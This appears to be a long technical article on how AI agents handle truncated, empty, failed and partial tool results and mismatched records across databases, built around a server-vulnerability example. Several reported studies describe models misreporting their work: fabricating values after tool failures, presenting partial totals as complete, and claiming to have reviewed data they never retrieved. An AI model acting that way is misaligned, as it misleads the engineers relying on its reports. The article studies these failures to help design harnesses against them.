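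| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match, no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match, limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always fetched the second record when the result included a count, so the finding that agents never ask for more probably doesn't hold for them. When there was no sign of a second record, they acted almost every time. Stating the limit in the tool's description worked much less well than noting it in the result, which may help explain the errors with five-item lists in WorkBench. The experiment measured actions rather than reports, so the exact rates may not carry over, but a model writing a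 report is just as unlikely to notice a missing page if nothing in the result points to it.

Zhao and colleagues used an AI model to classify the code of 418 lookup tools. Excluding tools from benchmarks, 40% of the tools that limit their results don't indicate that more exist. In 73 of these 85 tools, the underlying service provides this information but the tool's code drops it. Fixing those tools only requires passing on a field that already exists.

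Suggesting a next step in the notice also seems to help. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, found 518 cut results among 56,164 tool results from coding agents. The agents narrowed their search in the next step 76.9% of the time after a notice with advice on how to do so, compared with 44% after a notice without advice. Only 50 notices lacked advice, and the researchers didn't assign the notices at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

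The harness can also check a total count without relying on the model. If 25 server records arrive and the total is 50, the harness can fetch the second page itself or, if it can't, require the report to state that it covers 25 of 50 servers. Without that requirement, the model may present the 25 as the full list or invent the rest.

For some questions, the database can do the counting. Wood writes that when Datadog's tools could only fetch logs, agents guessed from a sample to answer questions such as which services had the most errors, and were often wrong. Datadog then let the agents write queries that count the errors inside the database and return only the totals. In some of the company's tests, this also made runs about 40% cheaper. In the server example, a counting query would return 50 whatever the page size. But the engineer still needs the names, so the assistant has to read both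 pages.

### Files the model can search

Another option is to save the complete result to a file and let the model read or search it. In *Dynamic context discovery*, Katz explains that the programming tool Cursor does this because cutting long outputs can lose important information. The method works only if the harness saves everything it cuts. In *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a bug report about Cursor's command-line version, a user reported that the shell tool cut outputs at 20,000 characters but saved them to a file only from 40,000, so agents could not see the full text of outputs between those lengths.

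Even when the file is complete, the model may not read it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that moved old tool results into storage and gave the model a tool to recall them. In 36 of 64 test settings, the models never used the tool, and having it available didn't improve accuracy. The study used four open-weight models, so the strongest models may behave differently.

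Saving search results to files can also make answers less accurate. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions about long conversations, with search results either put into the context or saved to files. With keyword search, saving results to files lowered accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and harness and made no difference in the tenth. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4 in Codex, from 93.1% to 55.2%. With a search that matches meaning instead of exact words, accuracy rose in five combinations and fell in five. The study doesn't establish what caused these differences.

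In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (October 2026), Zhang, Chundur and colleagues found one reason AI systems can misreport the data they retrieve. Their agents used a chemistry simulator to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. The simulator writes a long report, and an agent can also have it write chosen values to a second file with more digits. The researchers either put the report into the agent's context, shortening it if it exceeded 100,000 characters, or gave the agent a table of contents and let it open the sections it chose.

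When the report was in a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42–60% of runs, and usually answered from the file they had defined themselves. In one case, the report listed the acidity of a solution as 2.751. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file, truncated this to 2.750 instead of rounding, and so chose the wrong option.

To separate this effect from errors in the simulation, Zhang and colleagues stopped runs of GPT-5.2 right after the first successful simulation, then continued each run both with the report in the context and with the table of contents instead. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. The Claude models and GPT-5.4 had no detectable loss overall, although GPT-5.4 also often skipped the report.

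When told that the report was the authoritative source, the agents skipped it in less than 2% of runs, and they answered correctly about 99% of the time when they saw the right value. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, putting reports of up to 100,000 characters into the context, and using the table of contents only for longer ones, worked about as well. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help.

The wrong answers depended on options that differed only in the last digit, so a monitoring assistant is unlikely to fail in exactly this way. But it could similarly use the wrong source, for example by saving the first 25 vulnerable servers to its own file and later answering from that file instead of the full scan. A harness can reduce this risk by putting the full result into the context whenever it fits. If the result is too long, the harness can save all of it, identify the authoritative file,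 and check that the model has opened that file before it answers.

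## Failed, empty and partial tool responses

A tool can also return too little before any harness shortens the result. Suppose the assistant searches the payment service's logs for errors between 8:45 and 9:30 and gets no records. The service may have had no errors. But it may also have stopped sending logs at 8:50, the log store may have timed out, or the search may have covered only one of two data centres. The model can receive much the same text in all four cases.

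### Four things that can look like zero

| | What happened | What the data support | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True zero | The search covered everything and found nothing | The service logged no errors | The search isn't working |
| Missing value | The service sent no logs after 8:50 | Errors after 8:50 are unknown | There were no errors after 8:50 |
| Failed query | The log store timed out | The search failed | There were no errors |
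| Partial answer | The search covered one of two data centres | One data centre had no errors, the other is unknown | There were no errors |

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a system reporting missing information as zero. The researchers built a system that answers questions from retrieved passages, and asked it how much a company called Green Fields had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising. The system answered that the company "did not raise any funds in December 2018", when it should have answered that the passages didn't contain this information.

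*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying how business agents should behave, warns of the same mistake in monitoring, where an agent diagnoses "no outage" because it can't reach the telemetry. The mistake is particularly bad here because an outage can itself stop telemetry from arriving.

A failed query can look the same as one that correctly finds nothing. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database of people for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The search returned 28,417 results when the job level was written as "vp" and none when it was written as "vice_president", but the service reported success both times. When the company size was in the wrong format, the service ignored that filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. An assistant could make the same mistake with monitoring data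 by searching for servers labelled "production" when the label is "prod".

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary tasks that used services like this one. When a query failed silently, the models noticed in 12% of cases and never repaired the query. In 41% of cases they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. The researchers chose search terms that the services enforce but don't fully document, so these rates apply to a difficult kind of query. Listing the accepted terms in the tool's schema (the machine-readable description of its inputs) reduced the number of wrong terms from 88 in 88 attempts to 0 in 89.

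Models can also mistake a correct result for a failure. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) found that when a database query correctly returned zero, some models treated the query as wrong and changed its filter, which gave them a wrong answer. When a model's Python program ran properly but printed nothing, the tool returned "Code executed successfully with no output". Some models took this message for an error. They ran the program again, or treated Python as broken and tried to count the words in a long file themselves, which always failed. These were mostly open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make these mistakes less often. But the message was ambiguous, and a tool could avoid the problem by reporting which file the program had written.

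### The 60 unscanned servers

In the server example, the results for the 60 unscanned servers are missing values. If the assistant searches the scan data for vulnerable servers, it will find 50. The search will leave out both the 60 unscanned servers and the 290 that the scanner cleared. If the assistant then subtracts 50 from the inventory total of 400, it will report that 350 servers are safe, although the data support this for only 290.

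The earlier estimate of about nine more vulnerable servers applies the rate among scanned servers, 50 in 340 or 14.7%, to these 60:

60 × 50 ÷ 340 ≈ 8.8

Even if the scanner had missed servers purely at random, chance could easily make the number anything from about 4 to 15.

Scanners rarely miss servers at random, though. If the 60 run an old operating system that the scanner can't log in to, they may also have gone without updates for years, and most of them could be vulnerable. If engineers installed them last week from a current template, perhaps none are vulnerable. The assistant can't tell which without finding out why the scans are missing. It can offer nine as an estimate if it states the assumption, but it should list all 60 servers as unknown, because engineers need to know which ones to patch.

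### Invented values after a failed call

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested what a model tells the user when a tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of an account or the processor usage of a server. The model had to call a tool, which returned one of eight kinds of unusable response however often the model tried. Two kinds had the status "error", and the other six had the status "ok" but didn't contain a valid answer. The main results cover the 688 questions that the tool was supposed to be able to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them.

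The researchers counted an answer as a fabrication if it gave a value without warning that the value might be unreliable. Fabrications include invented values, such as a balance of $4,182.30, and answers that repeat the tool's garbled output, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!". The researchers counted an answer as an unfaithful refusal if it withheld the value but gave a false reason, for example that the model can't look up balances. The dishonest rate is the share of answers in either group.

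This rate was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Nearly all of the 14.1% was fabrication. With the prompts that come with three agent frameworks, the rate ranged from 12.1% for smolagents to 24.7% for CrewAI, although the CrewAI figure comes from a simpler test procedure. The researchers examined the prompts of nine frameworks in all, and none told the model what to do when a tool fails.

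The kind of response mattered more than the prompt. These are the rates with the 14.1% prompt, from 86 questions of each kind:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
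| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |

The model never gave a dishonest answer when the status indicated the failure. The highest rates may overstate the danger because they count repeated values as well as invented ones, and a user who reads that a balance is "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to be misled. Outdated values are more worrying because they look just like current ones.

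The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt requiring the model to write a line before answering that gave the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. The model was to choose FAILED if the tool hadn't returned a usable value, and the prompt listed examples such as errors, nulls and unreadable text. The dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, or from 97 answers to 6. The instruction also helped with the framework prompts, but less. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas set aside for testing, and smolagents' fell from 12.1% to 5.8%.

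The experiment can't show the instruction's drawbacks, because every tool response in it was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The instruction also treats every empty result as a failure. That makes sense for an account balance, because an account should have one, but a search for errors may correctly find none. A monitoring assistant with this instruction might report a failed search whenever a system was healthy.

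### Totals computed from partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents that had more ways to recover. The researchers set up 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, then made one tool call in each task fail. Each task had another way to reach the answer. The nine kinds of fault included timeouts, denied permissions and results with some of the data missing. Four agents, using Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each did three runs of every suitable combination of task and fault, for 2,100 faulted runs in total.

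Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers with the known correct ones. It marked an answer as fabricated if the answer gave a wrong or unsupported value. It marked a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable, but also if the agent gave no result. The fabrication rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

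| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data caused by far the most fabrication. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was $48,750. The measured fabrication rate for partial data was 38.3%, but the true rate is probably higher, because the fault didn't change the result in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

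The agent's $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows it had received, but it had received only half of them and claimed to have them all. An assistant makes the same error when it presents 25 vulnerable servers as the full list. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, although the agent didn't invent any data. The error is difficult to catch because an answer computed from incomplete rows matches those rows. Code that checked whether the numbers in an answer matched the tool results therefore didn't help with partial data on its own. The researchers' monitor, which combined these checks with a stronger model, reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% over all faults, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data.

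To check that the content of the response caused the fabrication, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% with partial data and 0% with a denial. The agents seldom questioned incomplete or malformed data, and in 91% of runs with these two faults they repeated the affected call at most once. Reasoning before each step seems to help, since removing it raised fabrication with partial data from 38% to 52%.

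Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model. Their analysis supports this only weakly, because the kind of fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. The model matters too, since Llama 3.1 8B fabricated nearly five times as often as DeepSeek-V4.

The two studies seem to disagree about incomplete results. Responses that were cut off led to few dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' test, while partial data was the worst fault in Kaynar and colleagues' study. This is probably because the questions were different. The model can detect that the balance is missing when a user asks for one account balance and the response ends before it. But if a user asks for a total, such as the number of vulnerable servers, and half the rows are missing, the remaining rows still give a plausible total.

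The studies agree that declaring a failure helps. Sethi and colleagues' model did worst when the tool hid a value and reported success, while Kaynar and colleagues' agents mostly reported explicit denials honestly. An organisation that hides data from an assistant for security reasons should therefore have the tool return an error.

### Using the wrong tool instead

An agent that can't use the right tool may use another one. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change that makes completing it impossible or unwise, so the agent should decline or ask the user. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs.

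In one task, the agent had to read an application on a university's financial-aid portal, but the researchers had removed the tool for reading applications. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools and answered as if they had read it. Gemini 3 Flash claimed to have reviewed the application and reported "no sign that a disbursement schedule has been posted". The tool it had used returned only data about exemptions, so it could not have shown a disbursement schedule. Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, correctly declined to substitute another tool.

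Liu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration and don't report how often such substitutions happen. Using another tool is sometimes right, and in their benchmark an agent is supposed to work around a broken tool if another can do the same job. If the log store is down, an assistant can reasonably look for failed payments in the traces, as long as it tells the engineer it did so and doesn't report that the logs contain no errors.

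Agents often carried on after seeing a problem. Some tasks had problems that appeared only while the agent was working, such as a broken tool or conflicting data. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the problem had already appeared in a tool result.

### Why an added instruction can work here

A few lines of text nearly eliminated dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' study, but Kim and colleagues' agents acknowledged the warnings in their prompt and still misread the data. One difference is that a failed retrieval usually leaves a visible sign, such as a null or a garbled value, so the model only has to check whether the value it needs is there. To catch a misreading, the model has to recognise that its own interpretation is wrong, and no label in the data marks the error.

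The instruction also gave the model something to write other than an answer. Sethi and colleagues tried two prompts that told the model to check the tool's response but didn't name a failure state. These reduced the dishonest rate to 4.5% and 6.5%, while the prompt with the status line reduced it to 0.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the named failure state. This is plausible, but the status-line prompt also listed examples of failed responses that covered most of the kinds in the test, so the list may have helped too.

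If this explanation is right, instructions about missing data should do little when the data show no sign of a problem, because the agent will treat the rows it received as complete. Kaynar and colleagues found this pattern when they told their agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when permission was denied, but went from 38% to 40% when the data were partial.

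Telling models to be more careful can also make them withhold answers or refuse tasks unnecessarily. Min and colleagues gave models from three families the same question and the same facts, and varied only whether the evidence covered everything the question asked about. The models often treated partial evidence as complete when the text only implied that it was partial. Changing the prompt reduced unjustified "no" answers or unnecessary "unknown" answers, but didn't consistently reduce both. Liu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added a strict instruction to check each request and refuse if anything was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 40.1% to 62.9% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it completed far fewer of the tasks it should have completed.

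Putting the missing information into the tool's response avoids much of this trade-off, because the model no longer has to guess. *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether models notice deleted text, suggests that they miss deletions because they process text by attending to parts of it, and a deleted passage leaves nothing to attend to. A marker such as "missing line" gives the model something to attend to. The paper presents only initial evidence for this explanation, but the explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the newest models always fetched a second record when the first result included a count of two.

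### A response format that declares gaps

For the vulnerability search, the harness could combine the scanner's result with the inventory and give the model a response like this:

```
{
  "status": "partial",
  "data_time": "2026-12-04T22:00Z",
  "servers_expected": 400,
  "servers_scanned": 340,
  "records_expected": 50,
  "records_returned": 25,
  "missing": ["25 records on page 2",
              "60 servers without a scan"],
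  "records": [...]
}
```

The two pairs of numbers measure different gaps. The harness can close the first gap by fetching the second page, which raises the number of records returned to 50. The status remains "partial" because further queries cannot return results for the 60 servers the scanner never examined. The assistant can then report that 50 of 340 scanned servers were vulnerable at 22:00 UTC on 4 December and that the state of the other 60 is unknown. The status and counts come before the records so that they are kept if the harness truncates the end of the response.

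The same fields distinguish the four cases in the log search. A true zero has the status "complete", no records, and equal numbers of expected and searched systems. A timeout has the status "error" and no record count, because a zero would look like a finding. If the payment service stopped sending logs at 8:50, the data time shows this, and the status is "stale". If the search covered only one of the two data centres, the status is "partial".

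*Agentic Behavior Engineering* proposes similar labels for each piece of evidence an agent needs: resolved, empty match, lookup error and stale. If a required piece isn't resolved, the agent must name what is missing and either withhold its conclusion or pass the decision to a person. An empty match counts as a "no" only if the source covers enough to justify one. A harness could enforce a rule like this by rejecting any report of "no affected servers" unless the status is "complete".

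The expected number is the hardest field to fill in. For servers, it comes from the inventory. For logs, the harness can compare the services that sent data with those that normally do. If nobody knows the expected number, the field should contain "unknown" instead of being left out, so that the model's input records the gap.

Sethi and colleagues predict that declaring hidden failures would make answers more honest without any change to the model, but they haven't tested this. None of these studies tested a full format of this kind.

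A format also can't help if the tool doesn't detect that a query failed. The people-search service would have marked its zero vice presidents as "complete". In such cases, the harness can adopt a check from Li and colleagues and run the query again without the filter. If the number of results stays the same, the service may have ignored the filter. If it rises from zero to thousands, the zero may be correct, but the harness should check that the service recognises the search term before the assistant reports that nothing exists.

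## Matching records from different systems

A complete response from one tool can answer only part of the question. The vulnerability scanner's records contain machine names and software versions. An engineer who wants the servers patched also needs to know who owns them, and the inventory lists the owners. So the assistant has to decide which inventory record describes the same server as each scan record, and it can miss matches or make false ones.

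In the running example, the assistant received records for 25 vulnerable servers and looked up each server in the inventory by its exact name. Seventeen names matched, and the report listed only those servers.

### How a join drops eight servers

Databases combine tables with an operation called a join, which pairs rows that have the same value in the join key. An inner join returns only the pairs. A left outer join also returns the unmatched rows of the first table, with blanks where the second table's values would be. A full outer join returns the pairs and the unmatched rows of both tables. In SQL, the standard database language, a join is an inner join unless the query specifies another kind.

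Suppose the names of the 25 servers follow these patterns:

| Name in the scan | Name in the inventory | Servers | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| web-014 | web-014 | 17 | yes |
| DB-07.corp.example | db-07 | 5 | no |
| 10.0.4.12 | cache-03 | 2 | no |
| build-old | build-02 | 1 | no |

The scanner found all 25 servers vulnerable, but when the assistant uses an inner join to look up a detail about them, the result has only 17 rows. The other eight servers are dropped without an error message, even though the scan alone was enough to answer which servers are affected.

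A left outer join that starts from the scan records returns all 25, including eight without an owner. The assistant can then report eight vulnerable servers whose owner it couldn't find. But a later filter such as "owner is not the test team" would still remove those eight rows, because in SQL comparing a blank with a value gives neither true nor false.

The order in which the tables are joined also matters. If the assistant starts from the inventory and adds the 25 scan records, it gets 400 rows, and 383 of them have no scan result. Those 383 are made up of 290 servers that the scanner cleared, 60 that it never examined, 25 on the page that the assistant didn't fetch and 8 whose names didn't match. An assistant that reads a blank as "not vulnerable" will report all 383 servers as safe.

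### Why the same thing has several names

Most mismatched names differ only in format. *VulCPE* (Jiang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examined the US National Vulnerability Database, which many scanners use to match installed software to known flaws. It found inconsistencies, such as "Microsoft Corp" and "microsoft-corp", in 50.38% of the vendor names in the database's product identifiers. It also found 32,153 groups of names that differed only in capital letters, punctuation or special characters, and 11,064 groups remained when capital letters were ignored. It found only four groups with spelling errors, but could have missed some because its search required two vendors to share at least half of their products. Simple clean-up rules would therefore fix most of these names, just as ignoring capitals and removing the domain would fix the names of the five database servers in the example.

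Two systems may record the same vendor under different names. *Improving Discovery of Known Software Vulnerability For Enhanced Cybersecurity*, a 2024 paper, gives the example of WinRAR, which was listed under the vendor "win.rar GmbH" on a computer and under "rarlab" in the official dictionary of product names. Approximate matching can help, but somebody has to choose how similar two names must be to count as a match. Raising that threshold reduces false matches but misses more real ones.

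For server names, there may be no good threshold. One common measure of similarity, which Jiang and colleagues use to find spelling errors, is

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer name)

Any similarity threshold loose enough to match "db-07" with "db-07.corp.example", two names for the same machine, also matches "pay-db-1" with "pay-db-2", which are different machines. The first pair differs by 13 characters in 18, giving a similarity of 0.28, while the second differs by one character in eight, giving a similarity of 0.875.

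Identifiers can also move from one machine to another. Many networks reassign addresses, so 10.0.4.12 may have belonged to cache-03 during the scan and to a different server by the time the assistant consults the inventory. *A framework for comprehensible multi-modal detection of cyber threats* (2021) describes a system that links network records to machines using both address and timestamp. This requires a history of which machine had each address and when, and both systems' times must be in the same time zone. Cloud servers may exist for only a few hours, and their identifiers disappear with them.

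A false match is harder to notice than a missing one, because the joined table has the right number of rows and no blanks. Stale entries are just as hard to notice. If a server has a new owner and nobody updated the inventory, a correct match returns the previous owner.

One record can also match several. If the inventory has a separate row for each contact person, a server with two contacts appears twice after the join, and an assistant that counts rows counts it twice. Duplicate inventory entries have the same effect. In the example, if eight of the 17 matched servers have two contacts each, the inner join returns 9 + 16 = 25 rows. The assistant also started with 25 rows, so comparing row counts would not reveal that eight servers are missing.

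### What auditors found in real inventories

Real inventories can be much less reliable than the one in the example. For its *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026), the Office of Inspector General at the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) examined a full export of the system that tracks the agency's computers and other devices. The export contained over 25,000 records. More than 2,500 had no asset tag, the identifier that ties a record to a physical device, and 78% had no assigned user. Some devices were still listed as assigned to people who had left. An assistant could match all of these records correctly and still find no user for most of the devices.

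The Jacksonville Office of Inspector General's *IT Asset Inventory Control Audit* (2025) comes close to a real test of an inner join. The auditors compared the Florida city's official inventory of laptops and desktops with records from the software that manages the devices in use, matching the two by serial number and user.

| Where the device appeared | Devices |
|---|---|
| Both systems | 681 |
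| Inventory only | 507 |
| Management software only | 3,973 |

An inner join of the two systems would return 681 of 5,161 devices, or 13%. Some unmatched records are legitimate, because some departments buy their own computers and some city computers never connect to the user directory. The city's technology department also disputed some of the figures. But an assistant that joined these systems to find computers needing an update would miss most of them. These are only two public bodies, and auditors may look hardest where they expect problems, so other inventories could be much better.

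### The Data Agent Benchmark

The Data Agent Benchmark tests how agents cope with mismatched identifiers. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first spent about two months on interviews and analysis with six enterprises that were building such agents. The enterprises came from technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, online software and healthcare. They supplied questions their staff ask, the layout of their databases and the steps an analyst would take to answer by hand. At one of them, analysts match customers to accounts in the sales system by company name. They strip endings such as "Inc" and have to recognise that "IBM" and "International Business Machines" are the same company.

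The researchers identified four difficulties in these accounts. The data are spread over several databases, the databases format the same identifier differently, some facts appear only in free text, and some questions need specialist knowledge. The enterprises' own data were private, so the researchers built the benchmark from public data that they made messier. The benchmark has 104 questions over 17 datasets and four kinds of database. Every question needs more than one database, and 76 of them involve mismatched identifiers.

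Some of the changes were mild. In a dataset of book reviews, the column that identifies the book is called "book_id" in one table and "purchase_id" in the other. Others varied from row to row, so no single clean-up rule would work. The researchers added different prefixes to identifiers, such as "FY2023_" or "DOD-", and swapped characters that text-scanning software confuses, such as 0 and O. Each such character had roughly a 10% chance of being swapped, independently in each table, so its two copies agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The two copies of an identifier with six of these characters match exactly only about 30% of the time, even without the prefixes.

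Three agents answered every question five times. They received a description of the databases and hints about how the data had changed. GPT-5.5 in Codex was right 57% of the time on a first attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code 48%. The best agent answered only 70% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts. Newer models may well do better.

One dataset closely resembles the server example. Its four databases hold vulnerability records, affected products and CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. A typical question is how many vulnerabilities published in 2023 are in the catalogue and affect an Apache product. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 18%, followed by Gemini at 12% and Claude at 8%. All ten questions also require specialist knowledge and extracting values from text, so mismatched identifiers can't explain all of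 the failures.

To find out what went wrong across the benchmark, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 196 wrong answers:

| Main failure | Share according to GPT-5 | Share according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and data, faulty implementation | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | 11% | 13% |
| No real attempt | 1% | 1% |

The exact shares are uncertain, since the two models disagree by more than ten points on the top two rows. One of the researchers also checked 30 of GPT-5's classifications and fully agreed with 20. But the order was the same each time, and wrong data was a minor cause. Kim and colleagues' agents often overlooked relevant data, but they were searching for an unknown fault. These agents had a precise question and a description of each table. The table doesn't show how many failures were matching errors, because "faulty implementation" covers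 both unsuccessful attempts to clean the identifiers and arithmetic mistakes.

Husain (2026) reports in *Evals for Data Agents*, a note on a talk by Shankar, that the agents also often wrote a plan first and kept to it after the data contradicted it.

### Stopping early without a hint

Ma and colleagues then removed the hints. On a dataset of US government contracts whose identifiers had the row-by-row damage described above, Claude made 53.5 tool calls per attempt with the hints and 39.4 without them, while Gemini made 48.9 and 22.7. With the hints, the agents used many of these calls to work out which identifiers belonged together. Without them, the researchers report, the agents never discovered the damage and gave wrong answers.

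An inner join on damaged identifiers still runs and returns the rows that happen to match, so the agent gets a plausible table and has no obvious reason to keep looking. It would have to count the dropped rows or inspect the identifiers to notice the problem.

However, the hints didn't consistently improve scores. On the contracts dataset, GPT-5.5 fell from 50% to 38% without hints, but Claude rose from 34% to 40% and Gemini from 40% to 42%. The extra work prompted by the hints evidently didn't make Claude or Gemini more accurate, perhaps because identifiers this damaged are hard to match even for an agent that knows about the damage. On one question about sales staff, an agent had the right answer but changed it to a wrong one after seeing a hint about damaged identifiers that didn't apply to that question. Over the whole benchmark, removing the hints changed each agent's score by no more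 than four points.

All these scores may be somewhat too high, because the grading programs check whether the correct answer appears in the response and ignore any false statements around it. When the answer is a list, every correct item must appear, but extra items do not lower the score. An assistant asked for the 50 vulnerable servers could therefore list all 400 and pass. This means the benchmark can detect when a join drops records from a list, but not when it adds false matches.

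### Join errors and missing values in data pipelines

Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, counted join errors by auditing a benchmark where agents build data pipelines, which copy data from several sources into one database and reshape it into new tables. The SWE-Agent harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 660 columns that differed from the expected answer. Claude Opus 4.5 diagnosed each one, and a data engineer reviewed every diagnosis.

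| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty query logic other than joins | 221 | 33.5% |
| Wrong type of join | 157 | 23.8% |
| Other agent errors | 64 | 9.7% |
| Errors in the benchmark itself | 218 | 33.0% |

Incorrect joins caused the errors in 157 of the 442 columns that the agent got wrong, or 36%. Usually the agent used an inner join that excluded valid rows, or a full outer join that created spurious ones. One bad join can cause errors in several columns of a table, so there were probably fewer than 157 separate mistakes.

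The agent also mishandled blanks, sometimes replacing them with zeros, leaving them out of ratios that should have included them, or writing the word "Null" as if it were a value. Separately, it searched for "USA" in data that contained "United States". The researchers classified only four columns as purely blank-handling errors, but outer joins often produce blanks, so these errors can be hard to separate from join errors.

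A third of the mismatches came from errors in the benchmark. Some grading programs rejected a correct growth rate because it was a decimal instead of a percentage. Others rejected answers with a zero in place of a blank, although the instructions didn't specify which to use. In one table, the expected answers listed two people ranked about 306th by reputation as a website's "most influential" users. Correcting the grading programs and removing 30 unreliable columns raised the success rate of the same agent and model from 22.66% to 32.51%. Low scores on data benchmarks therefore don't always mean that the agent was wrong, and people who want to test an assistant's matching need to check the answer key first.

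### Language models as matchers

The assistant could perhaps read the records and judge whether they match, a task researchers call entity matching. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained small language models to do this, in 1,215 runs on nine datasets of products, software, publications, books and films. Models that read both records together did better than models that processed each record separately and compared the results. Larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, weren't consistently better. When the test data differed from the training data, the larger models could rely more on shortcuts that had worked in training, and then made more false matches. Models that wrote out their decision as text did best on unfamiliar record formats. The study doesn't show how well a much larger model inside an assistant would match server records, but it gives little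 reason to assume that a bigger model alone would fix the problem.

The number of comparisons is another obstacle. Comparing each of 340 scan records with each of 400 inventory records takes 136,000 comparisons, so matching systems normally narrow the candidates first, for example to machines at the same site. If this step separates two records of the same server, the model never compares them.

Before matching any records, the assistant has to find the columns that link the tables. In *LLM-FK*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on five databases. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of true links found with the share of proposed links that are right. Asking the model about each pair of tables scored 0.90 and 1.00 on the two small databases but only 0.69 to 0.75 on the three complex ones. Their own method first discards any link where values in one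 column don't appear in the other, then asks the model about the remaining candidates. It scored at least 0.93 on all five databases, but only 0.53 to 0.92 when the researchers hid the table and column names.

That first check works well inside one database, where linked columns contain identical values, but it could discard the right link between two systems because they format names differently. In the server example, it would reject the link between the scan and the inventory, since only 17 of the 25 names appear in both.

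### Preventing bad matches and detecting them

An organisation can avoid much of this by giving each machine one permanent identifier and including it in every record. *CSTS* (2026), a proposed data format for security monitoring, does this for entities such as machines, users and services, and calls for explicit rules for resolving conflicting identifiers. This is the most thorough remedy but probably the slowest, because every system that produces data has to change. The systems must also compare identifiers by the same rule. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) points out that one standard for naming software packages defines the format of a name but not how to match it, so scanners can disagree about the same package.

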